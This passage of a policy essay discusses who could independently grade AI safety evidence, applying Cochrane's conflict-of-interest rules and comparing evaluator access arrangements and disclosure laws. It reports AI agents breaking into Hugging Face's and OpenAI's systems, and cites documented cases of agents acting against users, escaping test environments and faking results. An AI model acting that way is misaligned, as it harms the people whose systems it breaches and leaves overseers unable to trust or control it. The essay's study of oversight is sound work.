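| Researcher whose grant comes from a donor with a stake in a developer | No specific rule |

Shares are a bigger problem for conflict-of-interest rules in AI than in most of medicine. Cochrane's policy is unclear about whether shareholders count as part-owners. Macbeth and colleagues also set no minimum amount for financial interests and don't mention pension or index funds. Many of these funds hold Alphabet and Microsoft, so a literal reading could give almost anyone with a private pension a conflict of interest. A grading body should exempt diversified funds but count shares that a former employee kept after leaving a developer, however long ago, because those shares could be worth far more than a speaking fee.

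Cochrane's rules have no exact equivalent to free model access. The closest is a company giving independent researchers a drug or test for their trial. Macbeth and colleagues call this material support, and it doesn't stop those researchers from leading a review. But a developer can also give an evaluator credits worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which looks more like research funding. It would be sensible to treat credits as funding if they can be used for anything except the agreed test. Access that a developer gives to every qualified researcher on the same terms should also be treated as less of a conflict of interest than a private gift.

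Cochrane's conflict-of-interest rules would allow some paid evaluators and exclude others. Money that a developer pays to an evaluator's employer isn't a conflict for staff who don't control it, but Cochrane excludes anyone who works for a business with a financial interest in the topic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its safety work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore seems to have a financial interest in Claude's sales, so its employees should probably not be authors. An evaluation firm with no other business with Anthropic would be a harder case.

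Donors are the least clear case. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Cochrane's rules on company payments would not apply to a researcher who lives on a grant from that fund, because the grant comes from a charitable source. Macbeth and colleagues recognise that a charity with a strong position may try to influence a review, but they say it is "not possible to draft specific rules". They tell editors to discuss the risk with the review's authors and, if it looks serious, with the conflict-of-interest panel.

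That gap could decide whether a team qualifies. A team of six might include a first author and a last author without any ties, the professor with the Google grant, the statistician, the evaluator with free access and the researcher on the donor's grant. If the editors count free access as a conflict, two of the six have conflicts and the team passes. If they also count the donor's grant, three have conflicts and the team fails. Even if the team passes, only two members have no link to a developer, and they might not be the ones who know the most about jailbreaks.

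A developer could also unintentionally disqualify a review by hiring one of its authors partway through. Cochrane's ban on company employees lasts until publication, and Cochrane generally doesn't let a team fix a breach by changing its list of authors once work has begun. This would be an occasional problem in medicine but could happen often in AI, where Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. A grading body would need a procedure for removing such an author and having someone else repeat that person's judgements.

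Cochrane's rules for peer reviewers are also stricter than current practice in AI. It doesn't accept peer reviewers who work for a company with an interest in the topic or who have a direct financial interest. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A grading body could still ask developers to correct factual errors, but it should publish their comments and leave peer review to others.

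There are probably enough eligible people for a handful of reviews. Subtracting the four developers' staff from the 2025 estimate leaves about 550 jobs, though some of the people in them will be ineligible because they left a developer too recently or depend on one for money. Eligible people will be scarcer in specialised subjects. For instance, very few people without ties to a developer can have studied how a company trains its unreleased models.

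### What OpenAI let investigators see

A developer that cooperates can let outsiders examine its records, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

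The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It also restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to analyse the records with OpenAI's models.

The data improved between visits. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Records selected this way can't show how typical the behaviour was. After METR pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI supplied a wider set. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

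METR then checked whether the set was complete by drawing 100 of the messages at random and trying to find the agent behind each one in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Reviewers who receive data from a company should always run this kind of test. OpenAI supplied the fuller set less than three weeks after the agreement, while the Tamiflu reviewers waited about four years for Roche's full reports.

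The investigators still couldn't check several things that a government would want to know:

- They couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for further data.
- They didn't examine related behaviour in training from May onwards, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
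- They didn't assess how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- They didn't judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.
- They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

The investigators didn't have time to read everything they received, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that took them some time to notice, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught any. Claude would have the same conflict of interest if it judged evidence about Claude.

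OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report to the company, and removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

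METR depends on good relations with developers, and its investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to return will face the same pressure, even if it takes no fee.

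A grading body could give the report considerable weight as evidence of what the agents did between those dates. The report would be almost no evidence that OpenAI's repairs work, because nobody outside the company tested them for it. The investigation also falls between Cochrane's two definitions of company involvement. The investigators didn't have complete control, because OpenAI decided part of the design and could censor the text, but OpenAI didn't control their analysis.

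Before its investigators began work at OpenAI, METR had called for wider access than they received there. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Its investigators at OpenAI could do neither for the main model.

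### Voluntary agreements and embedded evaluators

Most outside access still depends on a developer's consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute was to receive major new models before and after their release. Its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute.

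These agreements let governments run their own tests, so reviewers don't have to rely only on a system card. But an institute that tests a model before release may not see the developer's records, and may never learn how many internal tests the company ran or which ones it left out of the card.

Developers' written policies don't fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. In the framework, the company said it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed another signal, but it didn't mention replication. The score covers only the written commitment, so the company may do more in practice, but nobody could hold it to replication it hasn't promised.

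*Frontier AI Auditing* describes an exception in which OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss model, showed outside reviewers drafts of its risk assessment and asked them to criticize its methods as well as its results. With this kind of access, a grading body's reviewers could object to a weak test before the company ran it.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary promises to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Anthropic chose Accenture to be the first of these evaluators, and Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies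 they assess. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is a clear example of what they object to.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much better. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

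The terms on publication matter as much as access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. OpenAI had a much broader right in August, when it could remove anything non-public.

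Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the top one.

| Level at Anthropic | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

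SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A grading body couldn't rely on a set of reviews that Anthropic must approve, because unfavourable ones might never appear. SecureBio has already published a pilot review, and NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving it wider rights afterwards. Until then, a grader should at least ask Anthropic to publicly list every review it commissions, including those it doesn't approve, which would serve the same purpose as a trial registry in medicine.

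Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News. METR's position is weaker than those inspectors' because a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, whereas Anthropic chose METR and, as far as anyone has announced, could end the agreement. METR also can't see customer data or details of model architecture. Withholding customer data protects privacy, but without it METR can say little about harm to real users.

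Embedded evaluators also don't solve a grading body's problem on their own. The body needs comparable results from every developer, while METR's staff can see one company's records and publish their own assessment. Unless the agreement lets METR share test protocols and results with other reviewers, the graders will have to treat its report as a single source, much as Cochrane's reviewers treated the Kaiser analysis in 2006. METR would be a far more trustworthy source than Roche was, but the graders still couldn't redo its work.

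### Laws that could compel disclosure

An audit law such as Illinois's addresses one weakness of voluntary pledges, which is that developers can withdraw from them. But auditors often check whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can do so perfectly while relying on a badly designed test. An audit law's usefulness to a grading body depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the public sees the full report or only a statement that the company complied. The most useful addition would be to require developers to list every safety test they ran on a model, with the results or a reason for withholding them.

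The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 91 lets it request documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Unlike evaluators that rely on voluntary agreements, the Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

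These powers belong to the Commission, not to researchers. It can use them to check whether a company obeys the law or to investigate serious risks, and it has to protect trade secrets in what it receives. A grading body would therefore need the Commission's help. It might get that help through the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks. The Commission doesn't have to agree, and the panel couldn't freely publish what it received. Even a regulator may not hold the full records, as the Tamiflu reviewers found.

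Strauss and colleagues propose a system that would suit graders better. Companies would provide privacy-protected records of how their deployed models behave. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The law would protect companies from some liability for what they share, much as it already protects banks that report suspicious transactions. It would also protect researchers from legal action for investigating in good faith.

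Confidentiality is the weak point because graders couldn't accept the total secrecy that Roche asked of Cochrane's Tamiflu team. An acceptable agreement would let graders publish their methods, combined results and reasons for every rating. It would protect only the details that could help an attacker or reveal a user's identity.

### Comparing the candidates

The table assesses six kinds of organisation that could run the grading. The judgements are based on the terms described above and on Cochrane's history, and people could reasonably disagree with some of them.

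| Candidate | Access | Independence | Funding | Competence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Good: tests some models before release, by agreement | Mixed: no need for company fees, but part of a government with its own aims for AI | Public money, which ministers can cut | High in testing; little record of formal reviews | Good |
| Non-profit evaluator, such as METR | Very good at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Mixed: takes no fee for assessments, but needs developers' goodwill | Must raise money elsewhere; used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits | High in testing agents | Good: published about six weeks after the July attack |
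| Frontier Model Forum | Potentially the best, since its members hold the records, but they decide what to share | Poor: members would be judging their own products | Member companies | High | Could be good, if members agree |
| Learned society | Poor: has to ask | Fairly good, though some members work for developers | Typically members' fees, publishing, events and grants | Broad, but mostly part-time | Probably slow |
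| Existing review organisation, such as Cochrane | Poor: has to ask | Good: limits authors' conflicts and refuses interested companies' money | For Cochrane, mostly library subscriptions | High in method, low in AI | Slow: 36 weeks from last search to publication in the Alzheimer's review |
| New charity | None at first | Could be good, depending on its donors | None yet | Would have to recruit | Slow to start |

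The Frontier Model Forum is the easiest to rule out, because Cochrane's ban on commercial sponsorship would exclude an organisation of AI developers. It already helps pay for research, including the largest laboratory trial of AI and novices. It could also help by getting its members to report their tests in a common format, so that graders can compare the results.

Government institutes and METR know the most about testing, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the UK institute had 50 technical staff and METR had 31. But they also produce some of the best outside evidence, and Cochrane doesn't let authors grade their own studies. An institute could ask the employees who ran a test to stay out of the rating, but their colleagues would still be grading their employer's work. These organisations are more valuable as sources of evidence than as graders, and they could lend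 a few specialists to each review team.

A government institute also has to satisfy its own ministers, who may want to attract AI companies or to show that the country is safe from them. Even if Britain's institute took no company money, it could find it awkward to publish a rating that undermined a government announcement. The American institute's agreements last only as long as both the companies and the administration want them.

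A learned society, such as a national academy or an association of computer scientists, could appoint respected people without starting a new organisation. Its members could also help set the graders' standards. But societies usually produce reports through part-time committees that then disband, while a living review needs staff who search for new studies every month. Societies that run large AI conferences may also rely on sponsorship from developers, as NeurIPS does.

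Cochrane has the most experience grading and synthesizing findings, but it would be an odd host because its remit is health, its reviewers don't know AI, and it had a backlog of medical reviews in 2024. The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social policy, is closer in subject but would have to learn just as much about AI models. Either organisation could train AI researchers, lend its methods and check the first few reviews. Cochrane's current *Conflict of interest policy* for its own groups is also worth copying. Under it, declarations are public, and a group that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

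A new charity would begin with the fewest advantages, but it is the only candidate that could adopt strict rules from the start without giving up existing income or grading its own tests. At Cochrane's 2024 level of spending per review, ten reviews a year would cost up to about £900,000, excluding authors' pay and the lease of computers to repeat tests. Several governments could easily share that cost.

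Finding suitable private donors would be harder, because some of the people who give most readily to AI safety have also invested in developers. The charity could refuse money from anyone with a direct stake in a developer, or accept it only through a fund that the donor doesn't control and cap it at a small share of the budget. Refusal is simpler and easier for outsiders to check. A government could also impose a levy on developers and pass the money to the charity. This would cost the companies little and leave them no say over who received the money, though the government would have a say.

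The best arrangement would probably be for METR and the government institutes to keep testing models and negotiating for records, while a new charity grades how far to trust the results. At least four of the six authors on each of its grading teams would come from outside the developers and the evaluators whose tests they were grading. The charity would have no legal right to records, so it should publish every request it makes to a developer, with the date and the answer.
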